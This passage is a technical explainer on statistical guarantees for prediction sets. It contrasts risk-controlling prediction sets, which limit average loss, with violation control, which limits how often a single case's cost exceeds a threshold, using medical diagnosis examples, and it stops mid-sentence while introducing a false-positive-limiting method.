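# Risk-controlling prediction sets: limiting the average loss over a population versus limiting how often single inputs exceed a cost

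## What does a risk-controlling prediction set promise?

A risk-controlling prediction set (RCPS) is a machine-learning predictor that returns a set of possible answers for each input, with a statistical guarantee about the average loss, where loss measures how bad it is to leave out correct answers. The user picks a limit on the average loss, then tunes the size of the sets on held-out data so that the average over all future inputs stays below the limit with high probability. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the idea in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). Some users prefer a guarantee about single cases, for instance that no more than one input in twenty has a loss above some fixed amount. If every mistake has the same loss, limiting the average also limits how often mistakes happen, but when losses vary, the two guarantees can differ a great deal.

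### Sets, losses and risk

A risk-controlling prediction set is built from a black-box predictor, a trained model that people use without looking inside it. Given a brain scan, such a model might output a probability for each of several diagnoses, and people usually report the most probable one. A prediction set instead lists every diagnosis that remains plausible. It may contain one diagnosis for a clear scan and five for an ambiguous one.

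Bates and colleagues divide the labelled examples into two parts. They use one part to train the model and the other, the calibration data, only to choose λ, a parameter that controls how large the prediction sets are. Raising λ can add labels to a set but never removes any, and at the highest value the sets are large enough that the loss is zero (for a diagnosis, a list of every possible condition would do). Some value of λ therefore always meets the limit. An inaccurate model needs larger sets to meet it, but the guarantee is equally valid for that model. Because the guarantee limits only the loss, sets that satisfy it may still be too large to be useful.

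A loss function L(y, S) measures the harm done when the model returns the set S and the true answer is y. The method requires that the loss is never negative and never increases when answers are added to the set. The loss therefore cannot account for the unnecessary tests that an overlong list of diagnoses might prompt. The simplest loss is 0 if the set contains the true answer and 1 if it doesn't.

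That loss is the same for every miss, which suits medicine poorly. In the brain-scan example of Bates and colleagues, omitting "stroke" from the set for a patient who has had one incurs a loss of 100, while omitting "normal" for a healthy patient incurs a loss of 0.1, the lowest on the scale. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model gives a scan an 80 percent chance of being normal and a 1 percent chance of showing a stroke. Omitting "normal" then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and omitting "stroke" has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1. "Stroke" should therefore enter the set before "normal", although its probability is eighty times lower. Bates and colleagues prove that adding labels in this order, from highest expected loss to lowest, gives the smallest average set size for a given level of risk when each label has its own fixed loss. The proof assumes that the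 model's probabilities are exact, which they are not in practice.

The risk R of a set predictor T is its average loss over all the inputs it could receive. In symbols, R(T) = E[L(Y, T(X))], where X is a random input, Y is its true answer and E is the average over both. A large but rare loss adds to R only in proportion to how often it happens.

### The definition

A set predictor T is an (α, δ)-risk-controlling prediction set if

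P( R(T) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the average loss over the whole population is at most α. The user chooses α and δ beforehand. Bates and colleagues suggest thinking of δ as about 10 percent. There is no typical α, because α is in the units of the loss. Under the simple 0-or-1 loss, α = 0.1 means that the sets may miss one true answer in ten. With brain-scan losses of up to 100, the same α allows far fewer missed strokes.

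Chance affects both which scans a hospital draws for calibration and which patients arrive afterwards. Suppose a thousand hospitals share a patient population and a classifier, and each draws its own calibration scans and tunes its own sets with δ = 0.1. Some will draw unusually easy scans, conclude that small sets are good enough, and end up with a true average loss above α. The definition allows this to happen to about a hundred of the thousand, and it doesn't limit how far above α their losses can be. Such a hospital cannot tell from its calibration data that it was unlucky. Seeing more patients won't lower its true average loss R, because R was fixed when calibration set the size of the prediction sets.

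The other source of chance is the next patient. Some scans are harder than others, so the loss varies from one to the next. The definition doesn't show this variation because R averages over it. δ is therefore the probability that the hospital has a predictor whose average loss is too high, not the probability that a given patient gets a bad set.

R is also an average over the population, so the average loss over a finite group of patients can be higher. If a hospital reads 200 scans and misses one stroke, its average loss over those scans is at least 100/200 = 0.5, even if its true R is 0.1 or lower.

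Bates and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that calibration examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The model's training data may come from a different distribution, because the guarantee treats the model as fixed. A hospital that replaces its scanner or starts to receive a different kind of patient loses the guarantee until it calibrates again.

### Tolerance regions and conformal prediction

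Promises of this form go back to manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, had asked for guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method for constructing what is now called a tolerance region, which is computed from a sample and contains at least a set share of the population with a set probability. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) describes the method, which sorts the sample and uses two of its values as the ends of an interval. For any continuous population, the share that falls inside the interval has a probability distribution that depends only on the sample size and the ranks of the two values. With 46 observations, for example, the interval from the smallest to the largest contains at least 90 percent of the population with a probability of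 just over 95 percent. Abraham Wald extended the method to several dimensions in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947.

By 1952, statisticians already distinguished a promise that holds on average from one that holds with a stated confidence. *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a report by Proschan that the US National Bureau of Standards issued that year, gives the example of a battery factory. An engineer measures 30 batteries and finds a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90. For an interval that contains 95 percent of all batteries on average over repeated samples, the engineer must go 2.079 standard deviations to either side of the mean, from 5.65 to 9.39 volts. Some samples of 30 will give intervals that contain well under 95 percent of the batteries, and others will give intervals that contain more. To have 95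 percent confidence that the interval contains at least 95 percent of the batteries, the engineer needs a multiplier of about 2.55, by the usual approximation for normal populations, which widens the interval to roughly 5.2 to 9.8 volts.

Proschan also pointed out that the average share of batteries inside the interval equals the probability that the interval contains one future battery. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives this kind of average guarantee for machine-learning models. Its usual target is marginal coverage: the set for the next input contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the probability is taken over both the calibration data and the next input.

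For a model that predicts a number, the common split version computes how far the prediction is from the truth on each calibration example. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the interval for a new input extends to either side of the prediction by the 90th smallest of these errors. The error on the new input is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among all the errors, so it is no larger than that 90th value with a probability of at least 90 percent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this argument only requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Scans that a hospital draws at random from a finite archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

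A user who calibrates only once might want a stronger guarantee. If no two errors tie, a formula in Hulsman gives a chance of about 46 percent that the interval just described misses more than 10 percent of future answers. Nearly half of all calibration samples therefore produce a predictor with less than its nominal coverage, usually only slightly less, and the remaining samples compensate. To bring that chance below 10 percent, the user must use the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th, which makes the interval a tolerance region in the 1940s sense of the term.

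RCPS carries the tolerance-region type of promise over from coverage to general losses. Hulsman defines the four guarantees side by side, and in the notation used here they are:

| | On average over calibration draws | With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true answers that the sets miss | Marginal coverage: the expected share is at most α | Tolerance region: the share is at most α |
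| Any loss that falls as sets grow | Expected-cost control: E[R] ≤ α | RCPS: R ≤ α |

With the 0-or-1 loss, the lower row becomes the upper one. The confidence-type guarantee also implies a weaker guarantee on average coverage. A tolerance region with α = δ = 0.1 covers at least 90 percent of answers in at least 90 percent of calibration draws, so its coverage averaged over draws is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent.

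General losses are also useful outside medicine. Bates and colleagues test the method on photographs that each contain several kinds of object, out of eighty possible kinds. Their loss is the fraction of the kinds present that the set leaves out, so a set that includes nine of ten has a loss of 0.1. Ordinary coverage counts the same set as a complete failure, so the conformal method they use for comparison returns larger sets.

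### What a limit on the average leaves open

Under the 0-or-1 loss, the average fully determines how losses are distributed. If R is 0.1, a tenth of inputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. When the loss can take many values, different distributions can have the same average.

Three populations can all exactly meet a limit of α = 0.1 while distributing the loss very differently. In the first, every input has a loss of 0.1. In the second, half of the inputs have a loss of 0.2 and the rest have none. In the third, one input in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest have none. The average loss R is 0.1 in each, and no choice of δ separates them, because δ concerns only the calibration draw. The difference is large for the people affected. In the first population nobody is badly served, while in the third each person has a one-in-ten chance of the full loss. Violation control would distinguish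 the third population from the other two, because it limits how many inputs may have a loss above a threshold such as c = 0.5.

The same ambiguity appears in one of the applications in Bates and colleagues. They calibrate a model that marks the pixels of polyps in images of the bowel, with α = 0.1. The loss is the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model leaves unmarked, averaged over the polyps in the image. If each image has one polyp, the risk is 0.1 both for a model that misses a tenth of every polyp and for a model that marks nine out of ten polyps perfectly and misses the other one completely. A doctor can find a polyp from nine tenths of its pixels, but may not notice one that is unmarked. Bates and colleagues describe their goal as capturing 90 percent of the pixels "from each object with high probability", which is a stronger property than the one they prove.

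In the paper's introduction, Bates and colleagues similarly write that the method "limits the frequency of costly errors". That is accurate for a 0-or-1 loss. With the brain-scan costs, the definition limits a weighted sum of error frequencies, and the weights determine how much of one error can be traded for another. At α = 0.1, one missed stroke per thousand scans uses up the entire allowance. A predictor whose only error is to leave "normal" off the list for every healthy patient also stays within it. Bates and colleagues also write that a doctor could "safely exclude diagnoses outside the set". The definition limits the average cost of doing so over many scans, on a scale of costs chosen in advance, but gives no separate assurance for any single scan.

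## How does the calibration keep the average loss below the limit?

The hospital in the brain-scan example can't compute the risk R of its prediction sets, because R is the average loss over all future patients. It can only compute the average loss on its calibration scans. If it picked the smallest sets for which that average is at most α, R would exceed α about half the time, since a sample average is about as likely to fall below the true average as above it. Bates and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the calibration average, large enough that the sum falls below R in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws.

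### The procedure

Each value of λ, the parameter that controls set size, gives a set predictor T_λ with its own risk R(λ). If the model assigns each label a probability, the simplest choice is for T_λ to include every label whose probability exceeds a cutoff that falls as λ rises. Since adding labels to a set never increases its loss, R(λ) never increases with λ.

For each λ, the user computes the mean loss on the n calibration examples:

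R̂(λ) = (1/n) × [L(Y₁, T_λ(X₁)) + … + L(Yₙ, T_λ(Xₙ))].

From the calibration losses, the user then computes an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ) that is at least R(λ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This only has to hold pointwise, meaning for each λ fixed in advance, rather than for all λ at once.

The procedure selects λ̂, the smallest λ for which R̂⁺(λ′) < α at every λ′ ≥ λ. The user can start from the largest sets, shrink them step by step, and stop just before the bound reaches α. Bates and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor is an (α, δ)-risk-controlling prediction set.

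### Why a pointwise bound is enough

The user can search through many values of λ and choose one with the same data that produced the bounds. This may seem suspicious, because such a search usually invalidates the bounds. Suppose someone compares a hundred unrelated models whose true risks all lie just above α, and each model's bound has an independent 10 percent chance of falling below α. The chance that at least one model looks safe because its bound falls below α is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent.

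Monotonicity removes this problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let λ* be the smallest λ for which R(λ) ≤ α. Assume that R(λ) changes continuously with λ, so that R(λ*) = α. (If even the smallest sets have a risk below α, no choice can go wrong.)

1. Suppose the selected sets are too small, so that R(λ̂) > α.
2. Since R never rises with λ, λ̂ must be smaller than λ*.
3. The procedure selects λ̂ only if the bound is below α at every larger λ, and λ* is one of these. Therefore R̂⁺(λ*) < α.
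4. But α = R(λ*), so the bound at λ* lies below the true risk at λ*. This happens with probability at most δ.

λ* depends on the population and the model, not on the calibration data, so the pointwise guarantee applies to it directly. The bound may be wrong at many other values of λ without harm, because the search cannot get past λ* unless the bound is wrong at λ*. Bates and colleagues note that minor changes to the argument remove the need for continuity.

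### How large the margin must be

The simplest upper confidence bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the calibration mean falls short of the true risk by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives the margin, and the rule becomes

R̂(λ) < α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.303/2,000) ≈ 0.034, so the mean calibration loss must be below 0.066. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99%, by lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01, increases the margin only to 0.048. With 115 examples or fewer, the margin exceeds α = 0.1 and the hospital must use the largest sets, even if smaller ones had no loss on the calibration data.

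The margin grows in proportion to the maximum loss, which makes the rule nearly useless for the brain scans, where the maximum is 100. At α = δ = 0.1, the hospital would need more than 1.15 million calibration scans before any sets but the largest could qualify. Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding rule only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds in practice.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound takes the stricter of two inequalities. One is a sharper form of Hoeffding's, which replaces 2x² in the exponent with

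h(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)),

where t is the calibration mean and R a candidate for the true risk. The other, due to Vidmantas Bentkus, states that the calibration mean is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to fall to t or below as it would be with a 0-or-1 loss of the same average. The upper confidence bound is the largest R that still gives the observed mean a probability limit of at least δ. Both inequalities use the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 cannot vary much if its average is small. Its variance is at most R(1 − R), which is 0.09 when R = 0.1, whereas the simple rule allows for a variance of 0.25.

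For 1,000 examples with a 0-or-1 loss and α = δ = 0.1, the simple rule allows up to 66 misses, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound up to 82, and an exact binomial calculation up to 87. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact calculation whenever the loss is 0 or 1, including when it only marks whether an input's cost exceeds c. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound improves on the simple rule much more for the brain scans, where 2,302 scans are enough for a smaller set to qualify if none of them has any loss.

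The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound still includes a margin large enough for the worst case, in which every loss is 0 or 1. Continuous losses often vary much less. If every input had the same loss, the calibration mean would equal the risk and no margin would be necessary, but the bound would add one anyway.

The Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound, developed in 2020, adapts to the variance of the losses. In its proof, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each calibration example in turn that its loss will be below a candidate risk R. Each loss L multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − ν(L − R), where ν is the size of the bet. If R is the true risk, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Candidates for which it does reach 1/δ are therefore implausibly high, and the smallest of them is the upper confidence bound. The gambler bets more when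 earlier losses have varied little, so steady losses rule out high candidates sooner.

With 1,000 examples that all have the same loss, this bound needs a margin of only about 0.0024, compared with 0.034 for the simple rule. Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on a million simulated samples per setting, with true risks of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound was the tightest for every continuous distribution they tested and about as good as Hoeffding-Bentkus for 0-or-1 losses. They recommend it for all continuous losses with a known maximum. With this bound, a model's average loss may be very close to the limit α if its losses are spread evenly across examples, but must be further below α if it has rare, large losses.

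Bates and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a calibration set is big enough when the bound is within 10 percent of the true risk. They suggest about 1,000 examples for α = 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These figures are optimistic for 0-or-1 losses. At a true risk of 0.001, 10,000 examples contain about ten misses, and the exact upper bound after ten misses is about 0.0015, roughly 50 percent above the true risk.

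All of these bounds need a known maximum loss. Without one, a calibration sample of any size could miss a rare loss large enough to dominate the average. Bates and colleagues show that a bound valid for every distribution of unlimited losses would have to be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. Their alternative for unlimited losses assumes that the standard deviation is at most a known multiple of the mean. They also offer an approximate bound based on the central limit theorem. It is often tighter, but in their simulations with heavy-tailed losses it fell below the true average loss more often than δ allows.

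### Controlling the average over calibration draws

A user who accepts the weaker guarantee E[R] ≤ α can use a much smaller margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. With n = 1,000, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration mean may be as high as 0.0991, compared with 0.066 under the simple Hoeffding rule. There is no δ in the formula.

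The rule treats the next input as an extra calibration example with the worst possible loss, B. If the user could see the losses on all n + 1 examples, including the next input, they could choose the smallest λ for which the mean loss is at most α. If the examples are exchangeable, the next input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The user can't see the next loss, so the rule uses B instead. This never lowers the selected λ, and a larger λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

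Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the expected loss is not far below the limit α if the examples are independent and the losses have no jumps at predictable values of λ. Under these conditions, it is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 0.098 in the example.

As with ordinary conformal prediction, nearly half of users can end up with an average loss above the limit, and a larger calibration sample hardly changes that share. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) puts it at 48 percent for coverage with n = 500 and α = 0.1.

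### Growing data and losses that can rise

Both methods assume that the user calibrates once, on a sample of fixed size. A hospital that collects more labelled scans each month may want to recalibrate each month, but each recalibration is another chance for the risk to exceed α. Under mild conditions, if the hospital kept recalibrating forever, a margin designed for a single sample size would be too small at infinitely many sizes. Hultberg and colleagues derive a margin for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α at every sample size.

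At n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, the formula from Hultberg and colleagues gives a margin of 0.034, the same as the simple Hoeffding rule, because it uses the smaller variance that a loss with an average of 0.1 can have. With fewer than 53 examples, the hospital gets only the largest sets. As n grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no valid margin can shrink faster.

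The requirement that the loss never rises as sets grow is harder to relax. It rules out any penalty for false alarms. For losses that can rise, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. One repair is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss rises much for large sets, the repaired rule may leave no acceptable λ.

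*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the guarantee on stability instead. A selection rule is stable if leaving one example out of the calibration data barely changes the loss on that example. If leaving it out raises the average loss by at most β, compared with a reference rule that uses all n + 1 examples, then holding the reference rule's expected loss to α − β keeps the expected loss below α. For losses that never rise with λ, β is zero and the result is ordinary conformal risk control.

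For other losses, β can be large. One version of the method chooses from a fixed grid of thresholds and assumes only that the loss is between 0 and 1 and is zero at the last threshold. With 1,000 examples and 101 thresholds, the formula allows the expected loss to exceed α by up to 0.075. To be sure of staying within a limit of 0.1, the user would have to aim for 0.025. Angelopoulos obtains smaller excesses for smooth losses and for models that may decline to answer, but their size depends on how the loss behaves near the selected threshold.

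### What the experiments measured

In 2021, Bates and colleagues tested their method on the photographs with eighty possible kinds of object, using α = δ = 0.1 and the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound. They calibrated an existing image classifier on 4,000 photographs, measured its average loss on another 1,000, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. For the polyp images, they pooled 1,781 examples from several public collections, calibrated on 1,000 and tested on the rest. They used the same α and δ and again repeated the test over many random splits.

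For both experiments, they conclude that the method controlled the risk at the desired level. They show the measured risks as histograms, with one average per split, but give no figure for the mean risk or for the share of splits above 0.1. They also show some individual images, with the missed labels or pixels in red, but not how the losses are distributed over all the test images. The polyp results therefore don't show how often the model missed a polyp completely.

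Angelopoulos and colleagues report results for conformal risk control on the same kinds of images, with the same numbers of calibration and test examples. Across 1,000 splits at α = 0.1, the mean risk was 0.0987 for polyps and 0.0996 for photographs, with standard deviations of 0.0114 and 0.0052. Their polyp loss is the missed share of all polyp pixels in an image, without the averaging over separate polyps. If the risks are roughly normally distributed, about 45 percent of the splits had a measured risk above 0.1. Part of that variation comes from the limited size of the test sets, but a guarantee on the average allows a large share of splits to exceed the limit.

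In *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder*, Mohamed, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) counted how often RCPS exceeds its limit. They used models that receive a video and a description of an event and return the interval in which the event happens. They widened each interval by an amount calibrated with a Hoeffding bound at α = δ = 0.1. The loss was 1 if the widened interval left out any part of the true event, and 0 otherwise.

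The experiments covered 13 combinations of model, dataset and widening method, with 50 calibration draws for each. In 12 of the 13 settings, no draw led to a miss rate above 10 percent on the test videos. In the remaining setting, one of the 50 draws did, while the guarantee would have allowed about five.

The simple Hoeffding rule is typically this cautious. With 1,000 independent examples and a 0-or-1 loss, the actual probability of accepting sets whose risk is just above 0.1 is about one in 10,000, far below the allowed limit of one in ten. But the 50 draws in each setting are weaker evidence than 50 independent samples, because Mohamed and colleagues took each draw from half the videos in a single calibration pool and checked them all on the same test set.

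The caution made the intervals 1.4 to 14.8 percent longer than those from ordinary conformal prediction at the same α. The increase was smallest on the dataset with 7,811 calibration examples, where the final miss rates were 8.8 to 9.4 percent, and generally largest on the dataset with 625, where the miss rates were 5.9 to 8.0 percent. Since the loss was 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound would have given the same guarantee with shorter intervals.

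## What does a limit on the frequency of violations promise instead?

RCPS limits the harm of leaving diagnoses out of a set, but not the harm of adding wrong ones. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) presents FavMac, a method that limits the harm of wrong additions. FavMac can limit the average cost of the sets, much as RCPS limits an average loss. It can also limit how often the cost for a single patient exceeds a chosen amount.

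### A limit on single costs

Lin and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that checks patient records for diagnoses the doctors failed to enter. For each patient, the system returns a set of disease codes. They count the true conditions a set catches as its value, and a longer set catches more of them. But someone also has to check the wrong codes, which may take an expensive review or an invasive examination.

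Some wrong codes matter more than others, so each disease k has a severity weight w_k, which comes from official US risk scores. Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia, which share a code, weigh more than 25 times as much as diabetes without complications. The cost of a set S for a patient whose true conditions are y is the total weight of the false diagnoses:

C(S, y) = sum of w_k over every k that is in S but not in y.

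Violation control requires that, for the next patient,

P( C(S, Y) > c ) ≤ ε.

The hospital chooses the cost limit c and the allowed share ε. Suppose c is 10 and ε is 0.1, so at most one patient in ten may have a cost above 10. Suppose also that diabetes has weight 1 and metastatic cancer has weight 25. A patient whose set wrongly includes only diabetes has a cost of 1, which is within the limit. A patient whose set wrongly includes metastatic cancer has a cost of at least 25, which is a violation. That patient may go through unnecessary scans and a biopsy.

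The hospital could meet this limit by never suggesting a diagnosis, since an empty set has zero cost. Lin and colleagues therefore look for the sets with the highest expected value among those that meet the limit.

The probability in the definition is taken over both the calibration data and the next patient. It averages over all kinds of patients, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for patients with a particular condition.

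### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Lin and colleagues point out that their definition resembles that of RCPS but concerns the cost of a single case, which varies a lot, instead of an average over the population. They compare this to the difference between a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed property of a population such as its mean, and a prediction interval, which is a range for a new observation.

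In Proschan's battery factory example, more data narrows the confidence interval for the mean far more than the prediction interval for a single battery. With 30 batteries measured, the 95 percent prediction interval for one more battery runs from 5.65 to 9.39 volts, while the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of all batteries runs from 7.18 to 7.86 volts. If the engineer measured 3,000 batteries and found the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to between 7.49 and 7.55 volts. The prediction interval would still run from about 5.8 to 9.3 volts, because individual batteries differ that much.

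RCPS uses a one-sided confidence bound for a mean. Violation control treats c as a one-sided prediction limit, which the next cost exceeds with probability at most ε. The hospital fixes α or c beforehand and adjusts its sets until they meet the limit, whereas the engineer computes the ends of the interval from the data.

More calibration data therefore helps an RCPS user control the average loss more precisely, but it doesn't limit how the losses are spread across inputs. With α = δ = 0.1 and the simple Hoeffding rule, the mean calibration loss may be as high as 0.066 with 1,000 examples and 0.097 with 100,000, so the true average loss can be closer to 0.1 with the larger set. The share of inputs with a loss above c still depends on the distribution of losses.

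The three populations all have an average loss of exactly 0.1, but their losses exceed c = 0.15 at different frequencies. The frequency is 0 percent when everyone has a loss of 0.1, 50 percent when half have a loss of 0.2 and the rest have none, and 10 percent when a tenth have a loss of 1 and the rest have none. More calibration data would not change these figures.

More data can even make violations more common. It shrinks the safety margin, so an RCPS user can return smaller sets, and a smaller set never lowers the loss on any input. Losses that already exceeded c will still exceed it, and others may now exceed it too.

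Under violation control, the user does not set a limit on the average cost. More data can bring the violation frequency close to ε, but the average cost depends on how far the violations exceed c and how large the costs below c are.

### Four possible guarantees

Once the hospital has calibrated its system, the system has a fixed average cost R and a fixed violation frequency V, the share of all future patients whose cost exceeds c. Both depend on which patients happened to be in the calibration data. A guarantee on either of them can hold on average over calibration draws or with probability at least 1 − δ:

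| | On average over calibration draws | With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost R | E[R] ≤ α: conformal risk control | P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ: RCPS |
| Violation frequency V | E[V] ≤ ε: FavMac's violation control | P(V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ: RCPS with a loss of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise |

The average of V over calibration draws is the probability that the next patient's cost exceeds c, so E[V] ≤ ε restates the definition from Lin and colleagues. FavMac can also control the mean cost on average, with a rule like the one in conformal risk control.

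RCPS and violation control differ in both row and column of the table, so switching from one to the other changes two things at once. The comparison with confidence and prediction intervals explains the difference between the rows. The choice of column is separate and depends on how much protection the user wants against an unlucky calibration sample.

Existing RCPS theory covers the lower right cell. If the loss is 1 when a patient's cost exceeds c and 0 otherwise, its average is V, and an RCPS for this loss limits the violation frequency. The costs of false diagnoses rise with set size, whereas RCPS losses fall. The hospital can still use the method by ordering its sets from longest to shortest, because the general theorem of Bates and colleagues only requires the risk to move in one direction along the family of sets. RCPS can therefore limit either the mean cost or the violation frequency,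 depending on whether the user supplies the cost itself or its 0-or-1 version as the loss.

A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration draws could be very weak. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case for ordinary coverage. With a limit of 10 percent, one draw in ten could produce a predictor that is wrong on every input, while the other nine produce predictors that are never wrong. They prove that, without further assumptions, something close to this cannot be ruled out for two popular methods that use the same data for training and calibration.

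In split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate, the miss rate exceeds its limit by more than the simple Hoeffding margin with probability at most δ, according to a 2012 result by Vovk that Bian and Barber cite. A user who wants the high-probability guarantee can therefore run split conformal prediction with the limit lowered by that margin.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, measured how much more computation is needed when a limit on mean loss must hold with high probability rather than only on average. They used image classifiers that can stop at an early layer to save computation, and calibrated the stopping rule so that accuracy would fall by at most 5 percentage points. With 100 calibration images, the models skipped about 61 percent of their layers when the limit had to hold on average and about 46 percent when it had to hold with 90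 percent probability. The difference was smaller with 1,000 images.

### The letter δ and the word "violation"

Bates and colleagues use δ differently from Lin and colleagues, though both treat 0.1 as a usual value. For Bates and colleagues, δ = 0.1 allows one calibration draw in ten to produce sets whose average loss is too high. For Lin and colleagues, it allows one patient in ten to have a cost above c, a fraction this report calls ε. Their guarantee has no separate parameter for an unlucky calibration draw.

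Hulsman and Jazbec and colleagues use ε for the limit on the risk, where this report uses α. Lin and colleagues use c for both the limit on the average cost and the limit on a single cost.

The word "violation" causes more trouble, because many researchers apply it to calibration samples. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) test methods for cases in which future inputs differ from the calibration data. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 calibration samples of 200 examples each and set a 10 percent limit on the share of missed answers. With a reweighted form of conformal risk control, 42.8 percent of the samples led to a miss rate above the limit, and Lou and Luo say that these samples "violate the target". The average miss rate was only 9.5 percent, so a reader who took 42.8 percent for the share of inputs that went wrong would overestimate it more than fourfold.

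Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) use the word in the same way in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They calibrate a model that marks polyps and limit its average loss over the worst tenth of images to 0.2. They ran 1,000 trials, each with its own calibration data, and an earlier method exceeded this limit in 35 percent of the trials (not of the images). They describe that method as violating the requirement too often. They also remove the ambiguity with a table that lists each method's guarantees over test data and over calibration data separately.

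Lin and colleagues add to the confusion by describing RCPS, in their review of earlier work, as a form of violation control that focuses on the population cost. But they define a violation as one patient whose cost exceeds c.

### When each limit makes sense

An average suits costs that one party pays out of a single budget. Lin and colleagues suggest also using their cost function in health insurance, to measure the conditions that a plan was wrongly billed for. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and the average wrongly billed amount is at most $20, with a standard deviation of $200. Its expected loss is at most $2 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $63,000, so the insurer can predict its total loss almost exactly from the average. A large error on one claim does no special harm if errors on other claims are small.

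A limit on violations would be of little use to this insurer. Even if at most 1 percent of claims had an error above $500, the other 99 percent could each have an error just below $500 and together cost nearly $50 million.

A limit on the frequency of violations suits costs that people bear individually. A patient who has a needless biopsy gains nothing from other patients' error-free sets. With the weights used above, an average cost of 2.5 could mean that one patient in ten gets a false diagnosis of metastatic cancer and the rest get no false diagnoses. It could also mean that half the patients get five false diagnoses with a weight of 1 each and the rest get none. Violation control with c = 10 and ε = 0.05 would reject the first system and accept the second. Huang and colleagues similarly write that a system with good average performance may be unacceptable in a clinic if it fails catastrophically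 on a non-negligible share of cases.

The case for limiting the frequency of violations depends on whether c marks a real boundary, such as the point at which a patient needs surgery or can no longer afford the bill. If harm simply grows with cost, counting violations can favour the worse system. Suppose one system gives 4 percent of patients a cost of 100 and another gives 6 percent a cost of 11, with no cost to anyone else. With c = 10 and ε = 0.05, only the first system meets the limit, although its average cost is 4 and the other's is 0.66. Someone who cares about the total harm to patients would prefer the second, even though each patient bears the harm alone.

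The severity weights are also an imperfect measure of what a patient suffers from a false diagnosis. Lin and colleagues note that the weights correspond roughly to the expected cost of a condition, which is closer to what an insurer cares about. A false diagnosis of a serious disease would have a high weight but might burden the patient very little if a cheap blood test can rule the disease out. A hospital that wants to limit needless suffering would need weights based on the examinations that each false diagnosis leads to.

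Many hospitals have both concerns, because staff time for reviews comes out of one budget while each patient undergoes the examinations individually. If the sets form a single family from longest to shortest, a hospital can calibrate for each limit separately and use the setting that gives the shorter sets. Shortening a set never raises the cost of its false diagnoses, so both guarantees still hold. If each holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2δ.

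## How is a limit on violation frequency calibrated?

The hospital can calibrate a limit on violations without estimating an average. For each calibration patient, it works out how large the set could grow before its cost exceeded c. It then chooses a cutoff strict enough to keep about 90 percent of these patients within c. FavMac uses this approach for costs that can take many values, building on an earlier method that only counts wrong answers.

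### Counting wrong answers

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022) developed the earlier method in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* for tasks such as drug discovery. A model searches a library and lists molecules predicted to have a desired property, and a laboratory tests each one. Each false positive, a listed molecule that lacks the property, wastes a test. Ordinary conformal prediction tries to include the right molecules with high probability, which can require a very long list. Fisch and colleagues give up that guarantee and limit the number of false positives instead.

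They define two guarantees. If FP is the number of false positives in the set for the next input and k is the limit, the guarantees are

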